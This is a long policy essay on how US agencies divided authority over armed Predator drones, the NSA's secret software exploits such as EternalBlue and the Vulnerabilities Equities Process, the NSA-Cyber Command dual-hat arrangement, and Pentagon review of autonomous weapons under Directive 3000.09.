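Armed drones existed before the Predator. The Air Force had fired a missile at a ground target from a drone in a 1971 test, and the Navy had built a drone helicopter that carried torpedoes, according to Air & Space's *Hellfire Meets Predator*. But a missile system for an agency outside the Pentagon had no precedent, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement No. 7*.

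### Paying for the first flights

*From Threat to Threat*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, gives the fullest account of the early dispute. In early 2000 the United States had no reliable way to watch Osama bin Laden, the leader of al Qaeda, in Afghanistan. Officers on the Joint Staff, which serves the heads of the armed services, suggested either putting a powerful telescope on a mountain near one of his training camps or flying the Predator. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, brought the CIA into the project that spring.

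The CIA's executive director told the 9/11 Commission that the agency's managers saw both ideas as a "distraction" from more urgent work, and its operations directorate claimed not to have the $3 million or so that the flights would cost. In May the military warned that it could not deploy the aircraft that fiscal year unless somebody found the money within ten days. The White House eventually made the two sides split the cost, with the CIA finding $2 million for two months of trial flights and the Pentagon agreeing to provide $2.4 million.

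The equipment was ready by mid-July, but officials were still working through legal issues. Cabinet-level officials had agreed to the deployment by August 11, and the first Predator flew over Afghanistan on September 7. The government rated 10 of the 15 trial missions successful. On two of them, the cameras showed a tall man in a white robe who analysts judged was probably bin Laden.

No strike followed. The Predator was unarmed, so an attack would have needed cruise missiles or other aircraft, and Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, wanted evidence that bin Laden would stay where he was until they arrived. An armed Predator seemed likely to remove most of that wait, because the aircraft that found him could also fire.

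### Who pays, who flies, who fires

Clarke wanted the unarmed flights to resume in the spring of 2001. Cofer Black, who ran the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, preferred to wait for the armed version. The Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan, had spotted a Predator the previous autumn and sent fighter jets after it, and Black feared that they would shoot one down and show the wreck on television. Officers on the Joint Staff agreed with him, so the dispute was not simply between the CIA and the Air Force. They also said there were too few aircraft to fly missions and test missiles at the same time. Clarke thought these objections were all stalling.

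The written summary of an April 30 meeting of deputy cabinet officials recorded a consensus to start reconnaissance flights in July. Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, also remembered a consensus, but John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, believed the meeting had made no such decision. No Predator flew over Afghanistan in President Bush's first eight months in office, according to an Associated Press report that OODA Loop summarises.

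The armed version raised the question of money again. The CIA might be able to borrow aircraft from the Air Force, but each cost about $3 million, and somebody had to pay if one was lost. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, said the CIA should pay, and the CIA disagreed. Charles Allen, a senior CIA official who supported the project, later called the quarrel "ridiculous".

George Tenet, the CIA's director, raised more basic questions: what the chain of command would be, who would take the shot, and whether the country's leaders were comfortable with the CIA acting outside normal military command. Allen told the 9/11 Commission that he and the agency's executive director had said they would happily pull the trigger. Tenet was appalled and told them that neither they nor he had the authority to do it.

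Hadley tried to force a solution on July 11 by ordering the agencies to agree on sharing the costs by August 1 and to deploy Predators that could be armed by September 1. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, later said that this had failed and that she had to step in herself. The deputies met on August 1 and concluded that the CIA could lawfully kill bin Laden with a Predator, as an act of self-defence that did not break the presidential ban on assassination. They left their superiors to settle who would pay, who would authorise a strike and who would pull the trigger. The Pentagon's representatives took no position on any of this.

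McLaughlin then questioned whether the CIA should invest in the aircraft before anyone had decided to fly it armed. This was reasonable for a manager with a tight budget, but it gave the CIA a reason to wait for the White House, which was pressing the agency to commit. Clarke complained to Rice that the agency's leaders had to decide whether al Qaeda was a threat worth acting against.

The cabinet-level officials finally met on September 4. Black had told Tenet that they would have to decide whether Rice, Tenet, the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, or somebody else would give the order to fire. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, doubted that bin Laden would be as easy to hit as others suggested, and the treasury secretary, Paul O'Neill, was nervous about trying to kill an individual. Wolfowitz favoured a larger air strike. The officials discussed whether the CIA or the Pentagon should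 have authority to fire but did not decide.

Rice concluded that the country needed the armed Predator but that it was not ready. The military could consider it among its other options, and the CIA should consider flying reconnaissance-only missions. Tenet agreed to those flights soon afterwards. The 9/11 Commission found no formal summary of the meeting's conclusions, so its account rests largely on a CIA memorandum written the same day and on interviews with participants.

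### What the dispute delayed

The quarrel over money and command probably did little to delay the armed Predator. The Air Force officials who managed the programme told the 9/11 Commission that the dispute had no effect on their timetable, which depended on technical problems. The Hellfire was an anti-tank missile, and engineers had to change the way its warhead exploded before it would be much use against people. The spring tests were inadequate, so testing and modification continued through the summer. The version of the missile the Air Force planned until mid-2001 could not hit a moving vehicle.

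The programme's managers had an interest in saying that their work had gone as fast as it could, but the missile's known faults support their account, and the commission accepted it. The account covers only the engineering, and even if the missile had been perfect on September 4, there would still have been no agreement on who had the authority to fire it.

Calling the armed Predator "not ready" was also partly a judgement about acceptable risk. Armed Predators were in Uzbekistan three days after the September 11 attacks, according to the Mitchell Institute (2022), citing a history by the journalist Richard Whittle. Engineers cannot have fixed much in that time. The programme manager told the commission that they were still resolving technical issues on September 11 and "just took what we had and deployed it."

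Legal work also caused some delay. In 2000 it held up the first flights for up to four weeks after the equipment was ready. In March 2001 Tenet gave the White House a draft that would have allowed lethal action in a range of situations, but he argued that the government should decide on its policy before deciding on legal authorities. Hadley agreed, put the draft aside, and did not ask for new drafts until September 10. In the meantime the lawyers were waiting for a policy and had not refused anything.

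The dispute had its clearest effect on the unarmed flights. These aircraft had already worked over Afghanistan, but they stayed away from the spring until September, largely because the CIA and Joint Staff officers preferred to wait. The shortage of aircraft was a fair technical reason for some of the delay. The flights might not have changed anything, since the government had probably found bin Laden twice in 2000 without being able to act.

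### The first armed mission

On October 7, 2001, the first night of the American air campaign in Afghanistan, a Predator followed a small convoy into Kandahar. American officials believed the convoy carried Mullah Mohammed Omar, the Taliban's leader. The vehicles stopped at a compound and some of the passengers went inside.

Lieutenant General Chuck Wald and his deputy, David Deptula, were supposed to be coordinating the campaign from an air operations centre in Saudi Arabia. Deptula says that F-16 fighters were waiting 20 miles to the south with 1,000-pound bombs, which he wanted to use on the building Omar was in. Instead the Predator fired its much smaller missile at a truck outside. According to WRVO (2016), Deptula recalled Omar and everyone else coming out of the building, "like kicking an ant hill", and Omar escaped.

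Participants and reporters have given different accounts of who controlled the shot. WRVO reported that the Air Force lost control of the operation, and the CIA took over the aircraft remotely and fired. *The Story of America's Very First Drone Strike* reports that Air Force operators flew the Predator from the grounds of CIA headquarters in Langley, Virginia, while CIA analysts oversaw them. It also cites the memoir of General Tommy Franks, who led Central Command, the military headquarters in charge of the war. Franks wrote that his command had the final say on who would pull the trigger. Wald says that he and Deptula were kept completely out of the loop, "whether out of malice or incompetence I still don't know."

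A third version appeared in the New Yorker within days. According to The Independent, the article said that nobody had the authority to "push the button" because the CIA controlled the operation. CBS News summarised the same article differently, as saying that military commanders had refused permission. The Independent's *Enter the Predator, the unmanned plane sent in to attack the Taliban* reports that the Pentagon described the armed flights as a joint operation of the CIA and the Air Force.

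Most of these accounts can be reconciled if the power to operate the Predator is separated from the power to authorize its strikes. An Air Force crew operated the aircraft from a CIA site, and Central Command decided what it could hit. To officers in Saudi Arabia who had heard from neither, it would have looked as if the CIA had seized the aircraft. The New Yorker's story cannot be right about the whole night, because the Predator did fire, but it may be right about the building. It is also doubtful that the truck was empty. ABC News' *Early Predator Drone Pilot* (2014) quotes a passage in which the pilot, Scott Swanson, wrote that he saw a body thrown through the air after the flash.

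Divided control distorted this decision. Two sets of weapons were within reach of the same target, but the people in charge of the larger bombs did not know that the smaller missile was about to scatter everyone in the building. Omar might still have survived under a single commander, because Franks had reserved the decision on bombing the building for himself and might have refused.

Wald was angry enough to consider threatening to halt the campaign unless he got control of the CIA's aircraft. The Air Force soon won control of armed drones over Afghanistan, while the CIA kept using them elsewhere. On November 3, 2002, a CIA Predator killed six terrorist suspects in a car in Yemen. Airwars reports that Lieutenant General Michael DeLong, Central Command's deputy commander, gave the final order, although the attack is usually remembered as a CIA strike. DeLong was watching the video in Florida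 while Tenet told him by telephone which vehicle it was.

### The plan to move strikes to the military

In 2004 the 9/11 Commission recommended ending this arrangement and giving the Pentagon the lead in secret paramilitary operations, including covert ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Special Operations Forces (SOF) and CIA Paramilitary Operations* gives the text of the recommendation. Part of the commission's argument was that the country could not afford two separate capabilities for such work. Its examples, quoted in The Washington Times (2011), included "secretly operating standoff missiles". The CIA and the Pentagon both advised against the change, and Bush left the CIA's role in place.

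From 2004 the CIA's main campaign was in Pakistan, where it carried out several hundred strikes. Pakistan's government privately consented to many of them while condemning them in public. Former drone operators said in 2014 that a regular Air Force squadron in Nevada flew the agency's missions over Pakistan. If so, the Air Force still operated the aircraft, while the CIA had the authority to use them and the right to keep the results secret.

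In May 2013 President Obama approved new rules for strikes outside war zones. They required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt. Officials told reporters that the administration also preferred the military to carry out such strikes and meant to move the CIA's drones to the Pentagon over time. The strikes would then come under Title 10, and the government could more easily acknowledge them.

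Congress resisted, partly because the move would have shifted oversight of the strikes from its intelligence committees to its armed services committees. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate's intelligence committee, said the CIA had shown patience and discretion and that she doubted the military would do as well. Senator John McCain, a member of the armed services committee, wanted the military to take over. In December 2013 a military drone strike in Yemen hit a wedding procession and killed about a dozen people, by Human Rights Watch's count, which helped Feinstein's case. The next month Congress passed a spending law with a classified annex that, according to press reports, restricted funding for the transfer.

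The transfer never fully happened. By 2015 the two sides were reportedly dividing the work in Syria, where the CIA helped find targets and the military's Joint Special Operations Command struck them. In 2017 President Trump gave the CIA back wider authority to conduct strikes, according to press reports, and replaced Obama's rules with looser ones. President Biden required White House approval for strikes outside war zones when he took office in 2021 and issued tighter permanent rules the next year, but he left the CIA involved. In July 2022 an American drone, which press reports attributed to the CIA, killed bin Laden's successor, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in Kabul. Trump loosened the rules again after returning to office in 2025. Each of these presidents could change who approved strikes without a new statute.

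### Counting the dead under covert status

Because the strikes in Pakistan were covert, officials would usually neither confirm nor deny that a particular strike had happened. In October 2013 a Pakistani schoolteacher, Rafiq ur Rehman, told members of Congress that a drone had killed his mother in a field near their home a year earlier. The government had given his family no account of the strike that they could challenge, and no office would accept a claim from them.

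In January 2015 a strike near the Afghanistan-Pakistan border killed two al Qaeda hostages, the American aid contractor Warren Weinstein and the Italian aid worker Giovanni Lo Porto. Obama announced their deaths on April 23. He said he took full responsibility and had declassified the operation because the families deserved to know the truth. He also said that hundreds of hours of surveillance had shown no sign of hostages at the compound and that, on an initial assessment, the strike had followed his rules. The White House did not name the agency that carried out the strike, but newspapers identified it as the CIA.

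The case shows how much could go wrong even when officials followed the rules. They had been nearly certain that no civilians were present, but two Western hostages were. Outsiders learned of the error only because the president made an exception to the usual secrecy for these hostages, whose governments had been looking for them. No one has shown that secrecy caused the mistake, but it meant that similar errors with Pakistani victims could stay out of the official record, leaving Congress as a whole and independent investigators unable to learn from them.

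In 2016 Obama ordered the government to publish yearly figures on strikes and the deaths they caused. The first release counted 473 strikes outside war zones from 2009 to 2015 and between 64 and 116 deaths of non-combatants. It also cited outside groups' estimates of non-combatant deaths, which ran from just over 200 to just over 900. The figures combined the CIA's strikes with the military's and gave no dates or places, so nobody could check the government's count strike by strike. Trump cancelled the requirement in 2019. A statute already required the Pentagon to report each year on civilians killed in its own operations, but it did not cover the CIA.

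### Which agency should hold the drones

Supporters of CIA custody argue first for secrecy, because some governments will allow American strikes on their territory only if they can deny it, and an open military operation could cause them too much political trouble at home. Supporters also point to the CIA's own informants and its years of practice in watching a single person for weeks before a strike. Feinstein doubted the military for similar reasons.

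The argument from consent is weaker than it looks, because the Pentagon, like the CIA, can evidently help a host government hide American involvement if Washington agrees to stay quiet. In 2010, according to a leaked diplomatic cable, Yemen's president, Ali Abdullah Saleh, promised an American general that his government would go on claiming the bombs from American military strikes as its own.

The claim of greater skill is hard to test because the only official totals did not separate the agencies. The known failures do not show that either was more skilled, since the military hit the wedding procession and the CIA reportedly killed Weinstein and Lo Porto.

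The best argument for military custody is that it makes errors easier to expose. On August 29, 2021, a military drone in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon at first defended the strike but admitted the mistake 19 days later, after journalists had traced the driver of the targeted car and talked to his colleagues. They could do this because the military had publicly acknowledged the strike. The military also has public law-of-war manuals, courts martial, and a chain of command that runs from the president through the defence secretary to a named commander. CIA officers answer to the president through their director, and critics argue that civilians who carry out strikes lack the legal protection that soldiers have in war.

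Military custody would not guarantee any of this, because the Joint Special Operations Command can also work in secret and the Pentagon disciplined nobody for the Kabul strike. Requiring both agencies to report deaths would address uncounted victims more directly than transferring the aircraft to the military. The CIA would also lose much of the deniability that its supporters give as the reason for using the agency.

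## Cyber weapons: the NSA as holder and as judge

The CIA and the Air Force could keep track of their Predators by counting them, but a tool for breaking into computers is software, which a thief can copy without removing the original. Thieves stole a large set of these tools from the NSA some time before August 2016. Within a year, other people had used one of them in two of the most destructive computer attacks on record. For years the NSA had also largely decided for itself which of its tools were too dangerous to keep.

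### Why a flaw is both a weapon and a danger

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the program's makers never intended, such as read private files. An exploit takes advantage of that mistake. It keeps working on each computer until the owner installs a patch, which is an update from the makers that corrects the program.

The NSA's targets use much of the same software as the American public, so a flaw in Microsoft Windows that may give the agency a way into a foreign ministry also gives anyone else who finds it a way into an American hospital. Samir Jain, a former White House cyber official, said in *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a May 2017 Washington Post report syndicated in the Daily Herald, that popular software offers access to more targets but also exposes more people to harm. As a result, spies often most want to keep the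 flaws that the public most needs Microsoft to fix.

An intelligence agency will usually want to keep a valuable software flaw secret, while the Department of Homeland Security, which defends civilian networks, will want the maker to fix it. The NSA has reasons to want either, because it also protects the government's classified systems. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2017 and a former head of the NSA's hacking unit, argued that the government needs some flaws to use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticized governments for stockpiling flaws they often cannot protect. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2017), he compared leaks of these flaws to a theft of Tomahawk missiles.

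Much of this disagreement depends on how likely somebody else is to find the same flaw. RAND researchers who studied more than 200 exploits from a private collection estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover about 5.7 per cent of such flaws within a year. At that rate, an agency that keeps a flaw for five years runs a one-in-four risk of somebody else finding it (1 − 0.943⁵). A Harvard study from the same year, mostly of flaws in browsers and phone software, put the yearly figure at 15 to 20 per cent. At 15 per cent, the five-year risk is 56 per cent. Neither estimate includes theft. Both also predate AI models that search for flaws, and these models have probably made rediscovery more common.

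### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

American agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw. "Equities" are the agencies' different stakes in the decision. The process dates from 2010, but the NSA also had its own internal process for years. In the spring of 2014, President Obama's National Security Council began a new process that included the FBI, the CIA and Homeland Security.

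The Trump White House published a charter for the process on November 15, 2017. Inside Privacy attributes the publication partly to criticism that recent attacks had used flaws the government had kept secret. The charter favours disclosure unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. An agency must submit any newly discovered flaw that neither the maker nor the public knows about, along with a list of the affected products and a recommendation to disclose the flaw or keep it secret.

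| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the flaw | Agency that found it | As soon as practicable |
| Notify the other agencies | NSA, as secretariat | One business day |
| Claim a stake, then agree or object | Any member agency | Five business days |
| Discuss objections | Submitting and objecting agencies, with the secretariat | Seven business days |
| Decide | Equities Review Board | Monthly meeting, or sooner if urgent |
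| Tell the maker, if the board chooses disclosure | Usually the submitting agency | Seven business days where possible |
| Reconsider a flaw the government has kept | Equities Review Board | Every year |

Ten departments and offices sit on the board: the Pentagon, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce, Energy and the White House budget office. If they cannot agree, they vote on a preliminary decision. Any agency with a stake can contest the result, and the dispute goes up through the National Security Council, where cabinet officials and finally the president can settle it. The board can also choose a step between disclosure and silence, such as publishing advice on protecting a system without revealing the flaw, restricting how agencies use the flaw, or warning allied governments in secret.

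The White House coordinator directs the process, so the NSA cannot decide a contested case alone, but it takes part in most of the steps. As secretariat, it circulates the submissions, keeps the records and prepares the annual report. The Pentagon's delegation includes the NSA's intelligence and defensive staff, as well as Cyber Command. Anyone in government who finds a flaw in equipment or encryption that the NSA has certified must report it to the NSA, which then takes it to the board. The departments that mainly defend or regulate could in principle outvote the intelligence agencies, but an official from the Treasury or Commerce would find it hard to dispute an NSA engineer's estimate of what a flaw is worth or how soon an enemy might find it.

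The exclusions from review matter more than the NSA's role as secretariat. The ordinary review excludes flaws covered by agreements with partners or tied to certain sensitive operations. The agency keeps its own list of these flaws and reports them to the board's chair under rules in a classified annex. A seller can therefore keep a flaw out of the board's review by demanding secrecy as a condition of sale. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into the iPhone of a gunman in San Bernardino, California, then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details.

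Outsiders have little information for judging the results. Keith Alexander, who directed the NSA from 2005 to 2014, said that the government tells the makers about roughly 90 per cent of the flaws it discovers. That percentage does not show how dangerous the unreported flaws are, or how long the agency used the others before reporting them. According to a government report that became public in 2025, agencies disclosed 39 flaws under the process in 2023, ten of which had first come up for review in earlier years. The report does not include the number of flaws they kept.

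New America's *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017) welcomed the charter as new public information about a highly secretive process. But the charter is a presidential policy that a president can change without Congress. In May 2017 a group of senators had proposed the PATCH Act, which would have made the secretary of homeland security the board's chair, but Congress did not pass it. In Britain the defensive side leads the equities review through the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the public on security, but the centre is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA.

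### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows. The agency used it for more than five years, according to the Daily Herald, and one former employee compared the results to "fishing with dynamite". Some officials discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft. The same former employee said that the whole Department of Defense would have been vulnerable if a target had discovered the exploit and turned it against the United States.

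In its early years EternalBlue often crashed the computers it was used on, and NSA hackers needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target. The approvals restricted the NSA's own use of the exploit, but they could not protect the public if somebody copied it. No public record shows whether the interagency board reviewed the underlying flaw after 2014. The delay in disclosing the flaw does not seem to have come from a fight between agencies. The known debate took place inside the NSA, and the people who wanted to warn Microsoft had no separate agency backing them.

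In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published NSA tools for attacking products from companies such as Cisco and Fortinet. Fortune (2016) reported that officials leading the FBI's investigation soon discounted the theories that a leaker like Edward Snowden had released the tools or that Russia had broken into NSA headquarters. Investigators also found that Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, had taken home a huge number of secrets, allegedly including almost all of the agency's hacking tools. The public still does not know how the Shadow Brokers got the tools they published. Michael Rogers, then the NSA's director, told Obama that he considered himself accountable for the breach.

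The August release did not include EternalBlue. The NSA warned Microsoft after learning that thieves had it, on a date that has never become public, and the rest of the sequence is clear:

- On March 14, 2017, Microsoft issued a patch for the versions of Windows it still supported.
- On April 14, the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue.
- On May 12, WannaCry began to spread. It encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom, and it infected more than 300,000 computers, according to SC Magazine.
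- On June 27, NotPetya struck companies and public bodies in Ukraine and spread abroad. It looked like ransomware, but its victims had no real way to recover their files by paying.

The National Audit Office found that WannaCry disrupted at least 81 of the 236 hospital and health trusts in England. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya, which the White House estimated caused about $10 billion in damage.

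Both programs copied themselves from computer to computer without anyone approving each step, which makes them autonomous systems in the broad sense, though they followed fixed rules and could not plan or adapt as an AI agent can. The NSA could not recall or disable either one, which shows how little control it had over its own invention once other people had a copy. Marcus Hutchins, a young British researcher at a private security company, halted most of WannaCry's spread on its first day by triggering a switch its makers had left in the code, and he did so without authority from any agency.

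### What earlier disclosure would have changed

WannaCry arrived 59 days after the patch, so its victims could have protected themselves. The National Audit Office found that the infected health organisations were running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. Critics of the NSA still have a good case. The Conversation argues that users would have had far more time to update if the agency had told Microsoft five years earlier. An organisation that takes six months to test an update would still have been exposed in May 2017, but it would have been protected if the patch had come out in 2012.

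Two other benefits would not have depended on users' diligence. Microsoft would have built the fix into every later version of Windows, so many people who never installed updates would have received it with a new computer. Microsoft also provided free security updates for Windows XP until April 2014, so XP users could have received the fix before then. In 2017 they got a public patch only after WannaCry had begun to spread.

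Earlier disclosure would also have had drawbacks. A patch helps attackers find the flaw it fixes, so criminals might have built their own exploit in 2012 and used it on people who were slow to update. The NSA would have lost an intelligence source that its staff considered exceptional. Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the agency's deputy director, called disclosing every flaw "unilateral disarmament". But the NSA could have reported this one flaw, which was unusually powerful and affected software used worldwide, without agreeing to disclose every other flaw it found.

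Earlier disclosure would probably have made WannaCry much smaller, since WannaCry depended heavily on EternalBlue. It would have done less to limit NotPetya, which had other ways of spreading inside a company's network and could reach fully patched computers. By the end of May, the first patch had been public for two and a half months and WannaCry had shown the danger worldwide, yet NotPetya still infected unpatched machines in late June.

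The NSA's conduct in the months after August 2016 is harder to defend than its conduct in the five years before. By then the agency knew that outsiders had some of its tools, and investigators had reason to fear that they had many more. A former senior official said that the Obama administration decided to alert the affected companies because the exploits' intelligence value had already fallen. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit Long Before It Was Leaked* (2017) criticizes the agency for turning to disclosure only when it could no longer prevent a release. Cheney's 1990 order on the SRAM missile similarly came when there was less to lose by acting. Without the date of the warning, the public cannot tell how much of the delay before March 2017 was due to the NSA and how much to Microsoft's engineering work.

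Secrecy also weakened the warning. Microsoft rated the patch critical, but the government did not tell the public that thieves held a working exploit for the flaw. Goodin, in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*, stresses this failure to communicate the flaw's seriousness. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, thought the disclosure had worked but that a senior official should also have told everyone to install the patch at once. Such a statement would have come close to admitting that the exploit was the NSA's. But Homeland Security could have made it without naming the source, and two months of urgent public warnings might have protected more hospitals than the private message to Microsoft did.

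### The forum that the military took down

The conflict between watching and acting also arises when no software maker is involved. In 2008 the American military dismantled a web forum that the CIA and Saudi intelligence had set up to uncover extremist plots. The Washington Post reported this in March 2010, and most later accounts rely on its anonymous sources. *Spy Forums*, a post on the specialist blog Jihadica, identified the site as probably al-Hesbah, a leading jihadist forum of the time.

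The CIA argued that the forum was producing important intelligence. The military argued that extremists were using it to pass information to al Qaeda fighters in Iraq, which endangered American troops. According to the Lexington Institute's *Warfare In Cyberspace Grows Increasingly Complicated*, officials from the Pentagon, the State Department, the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies took part in authorising the operation. They decided to shut the site down and did not ask the Saudis to switch it off. The attack accidentally disrupted more than 300 other servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas and angered Saudi intelligence.

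The blog Jihadica called the lack of coordination between the agencies appalling, but a commenter replied that the agencies had all known what the others were doing and had disagreed about whether to let the forum run. The list of departments involved supports the commenter. Joseph Wippl, a former CIA operations officer, said in Boston University's *U.S. cyberattacks CIA Web site* that the military, which he called "the gorilla in the room", will always put American lives ahead of a clandestine operation. Closing the forum was reasonable if it was helping people to kill soldiers, but the method was much worse, because a request to the Saudis might have achieved the same result without affecting anybody else's servers.

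Accounts also differ on who carried out the attack. Gizmodo's *The Department of Defense Covertly Dismantled a Terrorist Message Board* names the NSA, while others name the military. The two are easy to confuse because the military's network-attack unit was based at the NSA's headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, and was led by the NSA's director.

Agencies kept arguing about the rules. When the military proposed standing rules in 2009 for responding to malicious software, the CIA objected to military operations abroad in what it considered its own domain, and the State Department feared that the military would disrupt a server in a friendly country without that country's consent. The Justice Department worried about setting a precedent for military action on domestic networks, and Homeland Security wanted to keep its lead role there. *Uncertain Rules of Engagement in Cyberspace* (Chesney,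 2011) takes this account from another Post report. The order that emerged in February 2011 limited the military to defending its own networks unless the president gave special permission. President Trump loosened the military's rules in 2018 and, according to press reports, also gave the CIA wider authority that year to run cyber operations without White House approval for each one.

### One officer for the NSA and Cyber Command

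The NSA was both spying and carrying out attacks long before the forum episode. Declassified documents collected by the National Security Archive show that it was assigned computer network attack in 1997. In May 2007 President Bush ordered it to attack the phones and computers that insurgents in Iraq were using to plan roadside bombings, according to Nextgov's *The cyberwar plan, not just a defensive game* (2009).

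In October 2008 a small team found Russian malware on a classified military network. Alexander, then the NSA's director, says that Robert Gates, the defence secretary, called him the following Monday and told him to set up a command combining the NSA's Title 50 authorities with the military's Title 10 authorities (Broadband Breakfast, *Four NSA Directors Address American Offensive Cyber Power*, 2026). Cyber Command opened at Fort Meade in 2010 with Alexander in charge of both it and the NSA. Officials meant this "dual hat" arrangement to be temporary, but every director since has held both posts.

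The NSA and Cyber Command share staff and a site. Chesney describes training meant to keep people's work for Cyber Command distinct from their work for the NSA, which may be identical. The distinction matters because a covert action requires a presidential finding, while intelligence collection does not. The law classifies an operation by its primary purpose. Chesney (2013) points out in *Computer Network Operations and U.S. Domestic Law* that the same code may gather information for months and then destroy the system it is on, and that the statute does not specify when to judge the purpose.

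Supporters of joint leadership say it makes operations faster and avoids the expense of building a second NSA. Army General Joshua Rudd told senators at his confirmation hearing in January 2026 that it provides unity of command, the same argument General Nichols made in 1948 for military custody of the bomb. One officer can also weigh an attack against the intelligence it would destroy without sending the dispute to the White House. That would have settled the 2008 dispute faster, though the CIA would still have needed someone else to hear its case.

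Opponents answer that the two jobs together are too large for one person, and that an officer who commands attacks may give too little weight to the intelligence lost, or too much. A review group appointed by Obama recommended separate leaders in December 2013, but he declined. Sharing a leader also means that one vacancy affects both organisations. When Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh in April 2025, both lost their leader, and an acting chief ran them into 2026.

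Judging by EternalBlue, the strongest reason to split the NSA from Cyber Command is that one officer has two different reasons to keep software flaws secret and also runs the secretariat of the process that reviews them. A split would reduce this conflict of interest but not end it, because the NSA would still hold the flaws and keep the records. Moving the secretariat to Homeland Security or the White House would address the conflict more directly, without breaking up a working military headquarters. The same officer also decides which AI models count as covered frontier models, while his agency uses one of them, Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

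Congress has barred splitting the NSA from Cyber Command until Cyber Command has its own command systems and the tools to operate separately, according to MeriTalk's *Rudd Vows Review of NSA-CYBERCOM Tie*. Rudd promised senators that he would keep the arrangement under review, and he still led both organisations in early October 2026. MeriTalk's *Sutton* reports that studies of a separate military cyber service, which could change Cyber Command's role, were under way in June.

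In September Rudd also announced a plan to replace the NSA's directorates with five "mission centers", for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. Sources quoted in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) say the agency's elite hacking group is likely to join the global intelligence centre, separate from the cybersecurity centre. The change could give the people who want flaws repaired a clearer voice inside the agency, but both centres would answer to Rudd. The plan's effect on the NSA's tie with Cyber Command was still unclear. Paul Nakasone, who led both organisations from 2018 to 2024, said the overhaul was probably necessary but that its success would depend on how well the agency carried it out (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is 'probably needed'*).

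## Autonomous weapons and Project Maven: who decides inside the Pentagon

The Pentagon's own offices decide together whether it may field an autonomous weapon, under Directive 3000.09, an internal policy from 2012 that Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, reissued in January 2023. No outside department has a vote, whereas the NSA has to argue with other departments over the software flaws it wants to keep secret.

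President Trump's AI memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews, according to the White House text. The deadline fell in early September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to who decides.

### Which weapons need senior approval

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may find, track and rank potential targets first. The policy requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander might exercise that judgment before launch. It does not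 ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the earlier edition.

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior review. Neither do these autonomous ones:

- weapons that defend a base, or a vehicle or ship with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment
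- weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, on the same two conditions
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

The defensive exemptions make sense for a ship's gun that has seconds to hit an incoming missile. The directive also does not cover mines, unarmed vehicles or any cyber tools. A program that spreads through computer networks on its own therefore needs no approval under the directive, however much damage the program could do.

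Any other autonomous weapon has to pass two reviews, and three officials must approve it each time.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
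| Human control | The design allows appropriate human judgment, and the weapon stops or asks an operator if it cannot keep to the intended time and area | Demonstrations have confirmed the human judgment, and operators have clear procedures to switch functions on and off |
| Failures | The design minimises their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and somebody is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
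| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy interference | Tests have assessed the weapon in those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy defence secretary can waive these requirements at the request of any of the approving officials.

### A munition that picks its own targets

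Suppose the Army wants a loitering munition, a small drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. An operator marks a box five kilometres on each side and sets the munition to attack any tank of one enemy model it finds there in the next half hour. Under the directive, a model of tank is a general class of target, not a specific group that an operator has selected, so the munition is autonomous. It is an offensive weapon that kills tank crews, so none of the exemptions applies.

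The Army would first show the three officials a design in which the munition breaks off the attack or requests operator input if it leaves its assigned area or exceeds its time limit. It would also need a plan for testing the munition against decoys and jamming. Any of the three could end the project by refusing approval. Once the munition was ready, the Army would return with the test results and a finished legal review, and the acquisition under secretary would replace the research under secretary as one of the three reviewers.

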